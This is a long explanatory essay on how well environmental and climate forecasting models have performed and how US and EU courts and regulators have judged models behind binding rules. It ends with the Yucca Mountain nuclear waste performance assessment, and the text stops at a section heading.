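James Hansen's 1988 projection, which featured in testimony to Congress, is the best known in the set. Hansen and his colleagues ran three scenarios and thought the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. It overestimated the subsequent warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. This explains only part of the error. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the projected warming is still roughly a fifth too high after allowing for the scenario. Hausfather and colleagues count the remaining difference as consistent with observations because it lies within the uncertainty.

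They also calculated skill scores against a forecast of no change. These scores use root-mean-square errors, so they aren't directly comparable with the plume model's earlier score. The average was 0.69 both for warming over time and for the ratio. Allowing for the scenario brought more projections within the range of uncertainty, but it didn't improve the average score because some projections did worse on the ratio.

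Predicting no change in temperature was a hard enough benchmark to beat in 1970, when people thought the world had been cooling for decades. It is a rather easy one for a model published in 1990, and extending the recent trend would have been a better benchmark.

There are other reasons not to read 14 out of 17 as an 82% success rate for climate models. Some projections are scenarios run on the same model, and all are tested against overlapping parts of a single temperature record. A projection can also be rated "consistent" because the test was weak. For the IPCC's 2001 projection, the uncertainty range for skill on the ratio runs from −0.13 to 0.98, which is compatible both with nearly perfect physics and with a result worse than assuming no change.

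The ratio is unreliable when forcing changes abruptly or stops rising. In Hansen's Scenario C, forcing is roughly constant after 2000, but the ocean is still warming in response to earlier increases. The same model therefore fails under Scenario C, although it passes under A and B.

Even with these limits, the result is impressive, and it is more useful to a regulator than the headline count suggests. An agency limiting emissions mainly needs to know how much warming a given amount of greenhouse gas causes. Most of the projections got that about right, though their modellers often misjudged how much gas people would release. Most overestimated future carbon dioxide concentrations, some by as much as 40 parts per million. Such errors matter as much as errors in the physics to someone deciding how high to build a sea wall, who needs to know how much warming will occur.

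The newest models are not always the most accurate. Some climate models available for the IPCC's 2021 report simulated faster warming than the historical record and other evidence could support. The IPCC therefore didn't weight every model equally when projecting future warming. It combined the simulations with observed warming and a separate assessment of how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, which produced lower projections than those of the hottest models. This is a sensible use of past performance, though it relies on judgement about which evidence should constrain the models.

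Success in predicting the global average also doesn't carry over to local weather. In *The Perverse Incentives of Climate Integration*, Winsberg (2026) argues that current climate models aren't designed to give reliable projections for the next 10–20 years or for small regions, and are particularly weak on local rainfall. He objects to research funders who require such projections anyway, for instance in studies of how wildfire smoke will affect health. Winsberg is a philosopher writing about institutions and doesn't check regional forecasts himself, but his warning about detail is a good one, because a model can produce a rainfall figure for every valley without any evidence that the figures are right.

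### Do the errors lean one way?

Companies facing an expensive rule often say that models exaggerate harm, and the Arizona forecast and Hansen's Scenario B fit that complaint. The clearest example of models understating harm involves the ozone layer, which lies high in the atmosphere and shields the Earth from ultraviolet light (unlike the ground-level ozone discussed earlier, which is a pollutant).

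In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Over the next decade official estimates of the eventual loss rose and then fell as chemists revised the reaction rates in their models. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. None of the official estimates had included this loss. The models left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the very cold polar air, which turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone quickly.

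By the early 1980s an official could have taken the falling estimates as a sign that the danger was shrinking. The reaction rates probably were getting more accurate. But the missing process lay outside the models, so varying the parameters inside them could not have revealed it. (The international rules that followed allowed for revision as knowledge improved.)

In 1997 the US National Weather Service underpredicted a flood of the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota, even though its forecast looked only weeks ahead and was based on a snowpack that people could measure. It predicted a crest of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet if it did. Oreskes recounts that residents prepared for about 51 feet. The river crested at 54.11 feet, and the flood caused between $1 billion and $2 billion of damage. The Weather Service had attached disclaimers, but local people treated the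 outlooks as facts, or as a maximum.

Some economic models have predicted poorly. Oreskes describes work by the political scientist William Ascher on development projects, most of which earned less than forecast. Their returns were so low that the funding agency would have rejected them had it known. She also cites *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller whose computer model predicted severe shortages of natural resources by the end of the century. By then, most resource prices were lower than when the researchers built the model.

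These cases don't support a general correction in either direction, but they suggest that a forecast's likely error depends partly on how it came to be used. An agency that funds only projects with forecast returns above some cut-off will tend to pick those whose returns were overestimated, even if the forecasts are unbiased on average. Likewise, a regulator who acts only on forecasts of severe harm will tend to act on overestimates. Forecasts that wrongly predicted little harm will mostly have led to no rule, so an audit of the regulator's rules will miss most of them.

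### What the better forecasts had in common

The global temperature projections had several advantages. They rest on the conservation of energy, since heat that enters the climate system and doesn't leave must warm something. They predict an average over the whole planet, in which many local errors cancel. Their main input, carbon dioxide, mixes through the atmosphere, so a few good measurements are enough to estimate its concentration well.

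Conservation laws alone don't make a model's predictions accurate. Groundwater models conserve water, but hydrologists still have to guess how much people will pump and what the rock is like between boreholes. Oreskes reports Konikow's finding that hydrological models typically failed because of unexpected changes in the forces acting on the system, commonly pumping, irrigation and the growth of cities.

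According to the National Research Council committee, water modellers routinely calibrate their models, while air quality modellers avoid calibration and have spent heavily on measuring the quantities their models need. The committee thinks the air quality approach may have produced the most comprehensive models in environmental regulation, though it acknowledges that air is easier to model than soil or water.

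Averaging also helps in air quality, where the committee expects models to do somewhat better over larger regions and longer periods. But a permit or a drinking-water limit usually applies at one place, and the mean error over 77 wells is a poor guide to the error at the well that supplies a particular town.

A forecast's accuracy depends more on how far the system moves from previously observed conditions than on the length of the forecast. Short forecasts do better than long ones, other things being equal, but the Arizona forecast failed over ten years, even though its model had been calibrated over forty, while some climate projections held up for about 35 years.

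Regulation is meant to create new conditions, so a model usually can't be fully tested under them beforehand. Unusual events sometimes allow a partial test. The National Research Council committee mentions checking air quality models during the Christmas holidays, when traffic falls and people burn more wood, and during large power cuts. A model that tracks pollution accurately through such a change has been tested on something closer to the effects of a new rule.

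EPA has also advised states to use regional air quality models to predict the percentage change in pollution instead of its absolute level. Suppose a model puts ozone at 90 parts per billion today and 72 after a cut in emissions, while a monitor now reads 80. The state multiplies 80 by 72/90 and predicts 64. If the model overstates both levels by the same percentage, the error cancels out. The method doesn't correct errors in the predicted response to the cut, such as those that arose when early ozone models left out vapours from vegetation.

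### Few models are ever audited

Oreskes writes that when predictions were checked later, the vast majority had failed, often quickly, and many results fell outside the model's error bars or went in the opposite direction. Hausfather and colleagues found that most of the projections they examined succeeded. The two claims are compatible because they cover different models. Hausfather and colleagues looked at one physical quantity, while Oreskes draws on hydrology, coastal science, economics and social science. The most detailed work she cites is Ascher's on economic and social models.

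Neither result describes a typical regulatory model, because hardly anyone audits typical models. Alley and Emery wrote in 1986 that hydrologists had paid surprisingly little attention to checking their predictions, although groundwater models were already almost routine. Two decades later, the National Research Council committee randomly sampled EPA's database of models and found that most entries gave only limited information about evaluation, and almost none included a plan for evaluating the model over its lifetime.

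Audited models are unlikely to be representative of models in general. An audit needs a preserved forecast and years of measurements of the same quantity. Those conditions favour well-funded models of well-monitored systems, which probably perform better than most. But scientists may also audit a model to find out why its forecast went badly wrong. Nobody knows which tendency is stronger, so nobody can adjust the published record to estimate how often models fail overall.

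Weather forecasters avoid this problem because they check all their forecasts. The US National Weather Service issues 10 million a year, according to Oreskes. An agency that bases a rule on a thirty-year forecast may get one chance to learn from it, and only if it has archived the model and kept the monitors running.

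## What courts require of a model behind a binding rule

In the United States, people who must obey a model-based rule can sue once it is final, without waiting decades for a post-audit. A federal court then judges the model on the evidence the agency had when it decided. The judges can't know whether the forecast will come true, so they ask whether the agency was reasonable to rely on it.

Most challenges fall under arbitrary-and-capricious review, which comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how federal agencies make rules. A court must strike down a decision that lacks a reasoned basis in the record, meaning the studies, data and public comments the agency had before it. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). An agency fails if it relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored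 an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be a product of agency expertise.

Some statutes call for "substantial evidence" instead. The court then asks whether a reasonable mind could accept the whole record, including the evidence against the agency, as adequate support for the agency's conclusion. Congress designed this test for decisions made after formal hearings, but several safety statutes also apply it to ordinary rules. Judges and scholars disagree about whether it is stricter for those rules. The Supreme Court has suggested that it is, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has said so outright.

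### Thirty years of challenges to EPA's models

Courts rarely require an agency to validate a model before relying on it, according to McGarity and Wagner's review of 30 years of lawsuits over models behind EPA rules (*Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*, 2003). But the agency must disclose its data and assumptions, answer specific criticism and explain why the model suits the situation. When EPA lost, it had almost always given vague replies to plausible, well-documented objections.

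Courts usually reject a challenge that argues only that a model could be more accurate, but they usually side with a challenger who shows that the model fails for their own plant or chemical, unless EPA responds with evidence. Challenges to a model's input data rarely succeed, and judges normally accept the agency's choice when qualified experts disagree.

McGarity and Wagner interpret the cases rather than count wins and losses. They treat some well-known agency defeats, including five discussed below, as outliers or possible outliers, which makes the remaining cases look more consistent. They also left out economic models and nearly all agencies other than EPA, so their findings may not hold for those.

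Judges are cautious partly because a model mixes questions of fact and policy. The lawyer Charles Case (1982), in *Problems in Judicial Review Arising From the Use of Computer Models*, pointed out that courts are supposed to examine an agency's facts closely but leave its policy choices alone. If a modeller picks the more worrying of two values for the spread of a plume, a judge may struggle to tell whether the modeller is estimating how the plume will spread or deciding how much risk the public should bear. Appeals courts, which hear most of these cases, can't hold hearings to take new evidence. Case thought judges could cope if they had more help, such as experts retained by the court.

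### Must the agency test the model first?

The leading case in favour of testing concerned two power plants on the shore of Lake Erie. In 1976 EPA limited their sulphur dioxide emissions using a model called Urban RAM. The plants' owner then produced studies showing that the model predicted concentrations well above those measured in the air. EPA replaced it with CRSTER, a Gaussian plume model, and in 1980 set much looser limits.

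| Plant | 1976 limit | 1980 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Eastlake | 1.43 | 5.65 |
| Avon Lake | 1.15 | 4.10 or 4.65, depending on the fuel |

The limits are in pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units. The judges later described the change as "400% more", but the limits roughly quadrupled, which is an increase of about 300%. Only permitted emissions increased. EPA had suspended the 1976 limits before the plants had to comply, and even the 1980 limits required some cut in their actual emissions.

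EPA had tested CRSTER at four other plants, but not at these two. Its manual called the model "generally accurate within a factor of 2", but in the tests CRSTER consistently underpredicted the second-highest 24-hour concentration. This was a serious fault because the national standard allowed one day a year above 0.14 parts per million, so the second-highest day determined whether an area complied.

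Several states and a lung association sued for tighter limits and won in February 1986, when the Sixth Circuit held in *Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that EPA had acted arbitrarily by relying on CRSTER without testing it at the site. All sides agreed that the lake affected how the gas spread, but nobody had measured by how much. In August the court reaffirmed the ruling but added that it did not insist "that all models be validated at all sites".

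McGarity and Wagner call the decision notorious and arguably an aberration, but that seems too harsh. EPA could have tested the model with about a year of measurements. It was loosening a limit rather than imposing one, and the known error made the looser limit look safer than it was. EPA had also failed to carry out the same court's 1978 order to require monitoring of emissions in Ohio. A court could weigh these facts and still let agencies use untested models in other cases.

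Ten years earlier, by contrast, the First Circuit had accepted a model without requiring a test against measured air quality, in *Mision Indus., Inc. v. EPA* (1976). Puerto Rico had replaced a blanket limit on sulphur in fuel with separate limits for each industrial source, calculated with a dispersion model. EPA's *The Legal Aspects of Modeling*, a training course for modellers, summarizes the objections: the model ignored turbulence caused by the terrain, used only a few weather stations, and had a potentially large statistical error. The court accepted EPA's answer that the errors were generally high only for short-term concentrations and that cautious assumptions elsewhere compensated for them.

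Courts don't automatically prefer measurements to a model. In *Columbus & S. Ohio Elec. Co. v. Costle* (1980), the Sixth Circuit, which was later demanding about CRSTER's accuracy, let EPA prefer its modelling to a company's monitoring data because EPA had good reasons to criticize the data.

### Does the model fit the situation?

Even a court that doesn't ask for a test will ask whether the model has anything to do with the case. The clearest example is the D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994). (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington, and it hears many challenges to EPA's national rules.)

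EPA had to decide which of 189 hazardous air pollutants posed a high risk even in small quantities. It modeled a hypothetical factory that emitted ten tons a year of a generic gas, at 20°C, from a single stack 10 metres high. The model predicted a concentration of 5.02 µg/m³ near the factory. EPA listed a pollutant if this prediction was at least ten times the concentration that a person could breathe for 70 years without harm.

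For methylene diphenyl diisocyanate (MDI), an ingredient of polyurethane foam, the safe concentration was 0.05 µg/m³. The predicted concentration was about 100 times higher, so EPA listed MDI. But MDI is a solid even at 37°C. It typically enters the air as fine particles, which the manufacturers said would settle quickly. EPA replied that factories probably released MDI at higher temperatures, in which case it would behave like a gas, but gave no evidence for this.

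The court struck down the listing because EPA had shown "no rational relationship" between the model and the chemical. The judges were otherwise sympathetic to modelling, and wrote that a model should normally be judged by how useful its results are rather than how accurate its assumptions are, which is close to Parker's idea of adequacy for purpose. They also rejected the complaint that MDI escapes from many points in a factory rather than one stack, because the manufacturers hadn't shown that MDI was unusual in this respect.

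The judges added that they would examine a model's poor fit more closely if an agency applied the model inflexibly. EPA had originally planned a "reality check", under which it would list a pollutant only if at least one factory reported emitting more than ten tons a year. It dropped the check because small factories don't report their emissions. That was a fair reason, but without the check, the listing depended on a model that gave the same concentration for every pollutant, whether it was a gas or a solid.

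An agency may need very little evidence to show that a model fits. EPA classifies some waste as hazardous using a laboratory test that simulates the worst case for disposal, a municipal landfill where acidic liquid seeps through the waste. Companies objected that mineral waste doesn't end up in such landfills, and in *Edison Electric Institute v. EPA* (1993) the D.C. Circuit told EPA to find some factual support for its scenario. EPA responded with a report that relied partly on eyewitnesses, who couldn't document what the waste was or who had handled it. In *Association of Battery Recyclers v. EPA* the court accepted this evidence for mining waste. It rejected the same scenario for waste from old gas plants because EPA had no evidence that anyone was putting that waste in landfills.

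### What if the evidence contradicts the model?

In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000), EPA had set its health goal for chloroform in drinking water at zero. It assumed that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose:

risk = slope × dose

If risk rises in a straight line from a dose of zero, every dose carries some risk and only zero is completely safe. If the body can cope with small amounts, doses below some threshold add no risk, and the goal can be higher than zero. An expert panel convened by EPA had concluded that chloroform didn't appear to follow the straight line. EPA wanted its Science Advisory Board, a group of outside scientists, to review this conclusion before EPA abandoned its usual assumption. The D.C. Circuit held that a future review didn't justify acting against the agency's own scientific findings in the meantime, and set the goal aside.

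This was hard on EPA, which was trying to have an important change properly reviewed. The judges stopped EPA from using one curve after its own experts had come to favour the other. They didn't choose between the curves, so the case settles less about thresholds than it may seem to.

In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2001), the D.C. Circuit reviewed emissions limits that EPA had set using a model of growth in electricity use. The model predicted a fall in use that the available evidence flatly contradicted. The court agreed that EPA could use a simplified model for such forecasts. But it sent this part of EPA's decision back for the agency to explain why results that looked arbitrary were reasonable, which left open the possibility that EPA could justify them.

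Courts don't expect an agency to restart a rulemaking whenever new data appear, because it would never finish. In *American Iron & Steel Institute v. EPA* (1997), the science on mercury changed shortly before EPA completed its water quality guidance for the Great Lakes. EPA was under a court order to issue the guidance, so it kept the old figure, noted the new evidence, and later told states that they could use the revised figure. The D.C. Circuit found this sufficient.

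### How the statute changes the burden

Most environmental statutes instruct agencies, more or less directly, to err on the side of protecting public health when the facts are uncertain. Others require agencies to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs. According to McGarity and Wagner, courts accept cautious assumptions much more readily under the first kind of statute.

In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit overturned a ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation in homes and schools. The statute required the Commission to weigh costs and benefits and to support its rule with substantial evidence. The Commission had combined a study of rats with measurements of formaldehyde in houses, and estimated that living for nine years in a home insulated with the foam added between 0 and 51 cancers per million people.

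One of the court's objections was statistically sound. In about two-thirds of the houses in the data, people had already complained about the smell, so the measurements probably overstated exposure in a typical insulated home. Its other main objection was that one experiment with 240 rats could not support precise estimates, but bigger experiments could hardly provide that precision either. At a risk of 51 per million, researchers would need nearly 20,000 animals to expect a single extra cancer (1 / 0.000051), and many more to distinguish the effect from chance. Scientists therefore give animals much higher doses and use a model to estimate the risk at low ones. The Commission had also not claimed much precision, since its range started at zero.

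Courts have upheld the same sort of reasoning under protective statutes. In *American Forest & Paper Association v. EPA* (2002), the D.C. Circuit let EPA keep methanol on the list of hazardous air pollutants based on cautious extrapolation from animals to people. In the Great Lakes case, it accepted a method that could derive a water quality value from as little as one short-term toxicity test on one species. Congress had told EPA to set numerical limits without telling it to wait for complete data.

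These cases don't show how much the statute alone mattered, because *Gulf South* differs from the others in its judges and stated test as well as in the role of costs. Even under a protective statute, an agency can't simply guess. In *Leather Industries v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit accepted that EPA could err towards overprotection but refused to allow "sheer guesswork" about how much selenium in sewage sludge would harm plants.

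McGarity and Wagner complain that a few strict courts have in effect punished agencies for admitting uncertainty. EPA has sometimes responded by hiding the weaknesses of its models, and has then lost in more typical courts because it explained too little.

### Was the model open to comment?

An agency may defend a model as guidance that doesn't need public comment. In *McLouth Steel Products v. Thomas* (1988), a steel company asked EPA to take its waste off the hazardous list. EPA refused, relying on a model of how contaminants would spread from the waste into groundwater. The agency had never properly invited comment on the model, which it argued was only a statement of policy.

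The D.C. Circuit concluded from EPA's use of the model that it was working as a rule, so EPA should have opened it to comment first. EPA had treated the model's basic propositions as settled and had shown almost no willingness to reconsider them. Replying to the company's criticisms later didn't make up for the missed comment period, because the court thought EPA's replies showed a closed mind.

In *Chemical Manufacturers*, by contrast, EPA followed the right procedure even though its model was a bad fit. It published the basis for the model, gave reasons for the assumptions, asked for comments on them, answered the significant comments and changed some parameters in response.

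Courts usually do not review a model, however influential, until an agency uses it in a decision with direct legal consequences. Tobacco companies challenged EPA's assessment of the health risks of second-hand smoke, and a district court ruled for them. The Fourth Circuit reversed in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corporation v. EPA* because the assessment did not require anyone to do anything. Other governments might ban smoking after reading it, but those bans would be their own decisions.

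### Predictions at the frontier of science

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rely on a prediction that nobody could test in advance. The Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in a permanent repository would release nothing significant into the environment, although no such repository existed. The Court held that judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science".

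Judges are therefore supposed to interfere least where the evidence is likely to be thinnest. The best defence of this is that somebody has to make the prediction, and judges would probably do it worse. The Commission's assumption was optimistic, although some people read the case as a licence for precaution. The same deference would protect an agency that predicted no harm and declined to regulate.

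In *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit deferred to EPA's disputed model of the cancer risk from ethylene oxide, a gas that chemical plants use to make antifreeze and plastics. EPA had estimated that the most exposed neighbours of some plants faced a lifetime cancer risk four times what it generally considers acceptable, and it tightened the emission limits. It had developed the model over 18 years, with public comment and outside review. The Texas environmental agency had a rival model, which put the risk about 3,000 times lower.

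EPA used data on about 17,000 workers from a federal study of people who had sterilized equipment with the gas. It fitted several curves and chose one made of two straight segments, steep at low exposures and gentler at higher ones. The choice of curve greatly affects the estimated risk for people living near a plant, because they breathe much less of the gas than the workers did. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 units of exposure raise the risk by 10%. On a single straight line, 1 unit raises it by 0.1%. If the increase instead reaches 8% over the first 10 units and then climbs slowly to 10% at 100, 1 unit raises the risk by 0.8%, eight times as much.

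The manufacturers objected that the study had few direct measurements of exposure before 1978 and had estimated the rest. They also said EPA had chosen its curve by "simply eyeballing" the data. EPA answered that it had used two statistical measures of fit as well as a visual check at low exposures, and that its reviewers had supported the approach and the choice of study. The court examined each step, found that EPA had responded to every objection raised during the rulemaking, and upheld the rule. It said it would give "an extreme degree of deference" to EPA's evaluation of scientific data, and would reject a model only if it bore no rational relationship to the data.

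The steps the court approved for choosing the curve were closer to calibration than to validation, because EPA compared the curves with averages from the same worker data it had used to fit them. That was a reasonable way to pick a curve, but it couldn't show that the curve was right for people living near a plant. The judges upheld the rule without finding that the Texas model was wrong, so a rule can survive even when two governments' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of thousands.

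### What the end of *Chevron* changes

Six weeks before *Huntsman*, the Supreme Court ended a different kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Under *Chevron* (1984), courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

*Loper Bright* did not end deference on facts, as Morgan Lewis stresses in *DC Circuit Makes Clear Loper Bright Did Not End Deference* (2024). *Huntsman* supports that reading, though perhaps less directly than the title suggests. King (2024) reported in *DC Circuit rebuffs bid to block EPA chemical emissions crackdown* that the challengers had tried to use the end of *Chevron*. But according to the MGKF Litigation Blog, which is written by lawyers, neither side raised *Loper Bright* and the court didn't address it. Either way, the court reviewed the cancer model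 under the older, deferential test for scientific judgements.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned the environmental review of a proposed railway in Utah. The Supreme Court, citing *Baltimore Gas*, told lower courts to be highly deferential to agencies' predictive and scientific judgements in such reviews. The case supports model-based limits only indirectly, because an environmental review informs a decision and does not itself restrict emissions.

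*Loper Bright* can still affect how courts review models. In *Chemical Manufacturers*, the D.C. Circuit cited *Chevron* when it held that the Clean Air Act allowed EPA to identify risky pollutants with a generic model. McGarity and Wagner argued that agencies should receive *Chevron* deference for cautious assumptions consistent with their statutes. Today a judge would decide independently whether the statute permits the method or calls for that much caution. If the statute does, and leaves the details to the agency, courts should still review the choice of model deferentially. A company with a weak scientific case therefore has a reason to argue about the wording of the statute instead.

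### European courts and hypothetical risk

European Union law addresses the uncertainty more directly. Under its precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to delay protective measures. The main case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, which the EU's Court of First Instance decided in 2002. EU governments had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The governments feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make related medicines less effective. Pfizer objected that nobody had proved this.

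The court upheld the ban. It held that the authorities could act before scientists had fully established whether the risk was real and how serious it was. But they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, one based on conjecture without scientific support. The data available at the time had to adequately support the concern, and the authorities had to assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allowed.

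The authorities had also departed from the opinion of their own scientific committee, which had not found an immediate danger. The court allowed this because the authorities had given reasons and had other scientific evidence to support them. EPA failed to offer a similar justification in *Chlorine Chemistry*, although it was defending an existing assumption while it waited for a review.

Under *Pfizer*, a detailed simulation alone would not turn a conjecture into a risk that justifies a ban. If modellers have assumed every step that leads to harm, the output is still conjecture, however many runs agree. They need independent evidence for at least some of the steps, such as resistant bacteria found in animals or signs that resistance can pass to bacteria in people. The "sheer guesswork" that the D.C. Circuit rejected in *Leather Industries* roughly corresponds to a purely hypothetical risk,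 but the wording of the particular statute matters more in the United States.

### The questions a model has to survive

None of these courts required proof that a forecast was correct. Taken together, their decisions suggest that a regulator should be able to answer the following questions before putting a model's output into a binding rule:

- Does the statute allow this use of a model, and does it favour caution or require the agency to weigh costs against benefits?
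- Did the agency publish the model, its data and its assumptions in time for critics to respond, and was it willing to change them?
- Did it answer each specific, documented criticism with evidence?
- Does the model suit this particular place, substance or activity?
- If the agency could have tested the model at reasonable cost, why didn't it?
- Do measurements or the agency's own experts contradict the model, and if so, why rely on it anyway?
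- What evidence is there for the risk apart from the model's own assumptions?

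## Nuclear waste rules that reach thousands of years ahead

Before it could open a nuclear waste repository, the US government had to replace the optimistic assumption accepted in *Baltimore Gas* with a calculated forecast covering a period longer than recorded history. Probably no existing institution will last long enough to check that forecast against the outcome, so EPA specified in its rules how confident a regulator must be without that check.

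The rules cover two sites. Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic rock in Nevada, was supposed to hold spent fuel from nuclear reactors, but it never opened. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), in a salt bed in New Mexico, has taken plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons work since 1999.

### How a performance assessment works

The forecast is called a performance assessment. For Yucca Mountain, the Department of Energy, which would run the site, has to produce it in roughly these steps:

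1. Analysts list the features, events and processes that might affect the repository, such as faults, earthquakes and corrosion. They may leave out anything with less than one chance in 100 million per year of happening.
2. They combine the rest into scenarios and estimate the probability of each. In one scenario nothing unusual happens, while in another magma breaks into the tunnels.
3. For each scenario they link several models in a chain that runs from rainfall to water in the tunnels, corroded canisters, dissolved waste, contaminated groundwater and finally the radiation dose to someone who drinks from a well.
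4. They draw a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range and run the whole chain, then repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.
5. They average the resulting doses, weighted by the probability of each scenario, and compare the average with the legal limit.

Averaging matters because the model multiplies its inputs together. For example, a run with 100 broken canisters, 2 litres of water entering each one per year and 1% of the dissolved waste getting through the rock might give a radiation dose of 0.05 millirem a year. (An American receives roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) A run with 1,000 canisters, 20 litres and 10% would then give 1,000 times as much, or 50 millirem. If 19 runs in 20 resemble the first and the other resembles the second, the average is about 2.5 millirem. That is about 50 times the typical result but well under a limit of 15 millirem, even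 though one run in 20 exceeds that limit more than threefold.

Rare events enter the average in the same way. An eruption with a chance of 2 in 100 million per year has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening within 10,000 years. If it exposed residents to 10,000 millirem a year, it would add 2 millirem to the average for the year 10,000. No resident would actually receive 2 millirem from an eruption, because the dose would be either 10,000 millirem or zero.

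The cutoff in the first step seems cautious over 10,000 years but less so over a million. An event just below it has about a 1% chance of happening in a million years, and if there are ten unrelated events of that kind, the chance that at least one happens is nearly 10%.

### Why the forecast runs for a million years

In 1992 Congress told EPA to base its Yucca Mountain standard on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy advised assessing the risk at its peak, which could come long after 10,000 years if the canisters lasted well, and thought an assessment was feasible for about a million years. However, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001) originally required compliance for only 10,000 years.

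In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period because it was not "based upon and consistent with" that advice. The court did not choose a period itself, according to *Court Deals Blow to Effort to Bury Nuclear Waste in Nevada* (2004), a news report reposted by Resilience. It also did not have to decide whether anyone could reliably forecast a dose a million years ahead, because the case depended on the wording of the 1992 statute. The court rejected the other challenges, including those to the choice of site, and both sides claimed success. Physics Today's *Court Rules Against 10 000-Year Radiation Safety Standard at Yucca Mountain* reports that the energy secretary was "pleased" and that Nevada's attorney general said the project was "stopped in its tracks".

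EPA (2008) responded with a two-part standard that limits the average dose to the person most exposed to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year from then until one million years. An earlier draft would have allowed 350 millirem a year in the later period and judged compliance by the median run, which the few very bad runs barely affect.

Someone living in the year 10,001 may therefore lawfully receive nearly seven times the dose allowed a year earlier, although radiation will presumably be no less harmful. The statistical argument for loosening the limit is that growing uncertainty can raise the average dose by itself, so a fixed limit would become harder to meet as knowledge ran out. If one run in ten gave 50 millirem in the example above, instead of one in 20, the average would double to about 5 millirem even though the typical run hadn't changed. But this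 doesn't explain why the limit should be 100 millirem, and loosening it makes the test most lenient for the period in which the evidence is weakest.

### What "reasonable expectation" requires

The Department of Energy must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the site, that there is a "reasonable expectation" of meeting these limits. *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), defines this as the Commission being satisfied, on the full record, that the repository will comply. The definition states that "absolute proof is impossible to attain". The NRC's *Reasonable expectation*, a section of its licensing rules, repeats it.

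The standard still bars analysts from leaving out an important parameter just because it is hard to quantify, and it requires them to consider the full range of defensible values rather than only extreme ones. The second requirement also prevents opponents from insisting on a calculation that assumes the worst value for every parameter. The definition sets no required level of confidence, such as 95%, so two commissioners could reach different conclusions from the same record without either misapplying the standard.

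The Department of Energy, as the applicant, has to persuade a regulator before it may build anything. In the court cases discussed earlier, the burden was usually on a company or state to show that an agency had acted unreasonably.

EPA also decided by rule some questions that scientists could not answer. The rule assumes that the exposed person drinks 2 litres of local well water a day and lives like today's residents of Amargosa Valley, a town near the site. Analysts must vary the geology and climate but assume that society, human biology and technology stay as they are when the department applies for a licence. They examine human intrusion separately, as a single borehole drilled by people looking for water. The dose calculated for the year 500,000 is therefore for a hypothetical person and does not depend on whether anyone lives in Nevada then.

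### What site data did to the water model

Planners liked Yucca Mountain because it was dry. Less than 200 millimetres of rain falls there a year, most of it evaporates, and the tunnels would lie about 300 metres below the surface and well above the water table. In the early 1990s, assessments typically put percolation, the water seeping down through the mountain, at a millimetre a year or less. If water moves evenly through the rock, its travel time is:

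travel time = depth × water content of the rock / percolation

With 300 metres of rock that is 10% water by volume, percolation of 1 millimetre a year gives 30,000 years.

In the mid-1990s, scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory tested rock from an exploratory tunnel at about the planned depth. In several places, mostly near faults, they found more chlorine-36 than occurs naturally. Nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s had released large amounts of this radioactive isotope into the atmosphere, so some water had apparently travelled down from the surface in about 50 years.

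By the late 1990s, scientists had also raised their estimates of average percolation to roughly 5 millimetres a year. In the formula, that cuts the travel time to 6,000 years, which is still far too long. A travel time of 50 years would need percolation of 600 millimetres a year, at least three times the rainfall. Since no plausible percolation rate could make the even-flow model produce such a short travel time, analysts had to include some fast flow through cracks in their models. This was structural uncertainty, as with the two lake curves, but here scientists could check the model by digging a tunnel.

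The evidence for fast flow is disputed. A team led by the US Geological Survey later tested new samples and did not find the chlorine-36 signal, and the two groups never fully explained the disagreement. The higher percolation estimate also relied on other evidence.

The department increasingly relied on canisters with an outer layer of corrosion-resistant nickel alloy, and on titanium shields to keep dripping water off them. This made its predictions depend less on how water moves through the rock and more on how fast the metal corrodes. A canister wall 25 millimetres thick would last 2.5 million years if it lost 10 nanometres a year, and 250,000 years if it lost 100. A five-year laboratory test at the slower rate removes only 50 nanometres, so an analyst has to extrapolate by a factor of 500,000 to cover the whole wall. EPA's rule lets the department assume a constant corrosion rate for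 the full million years.

### A repository that opened

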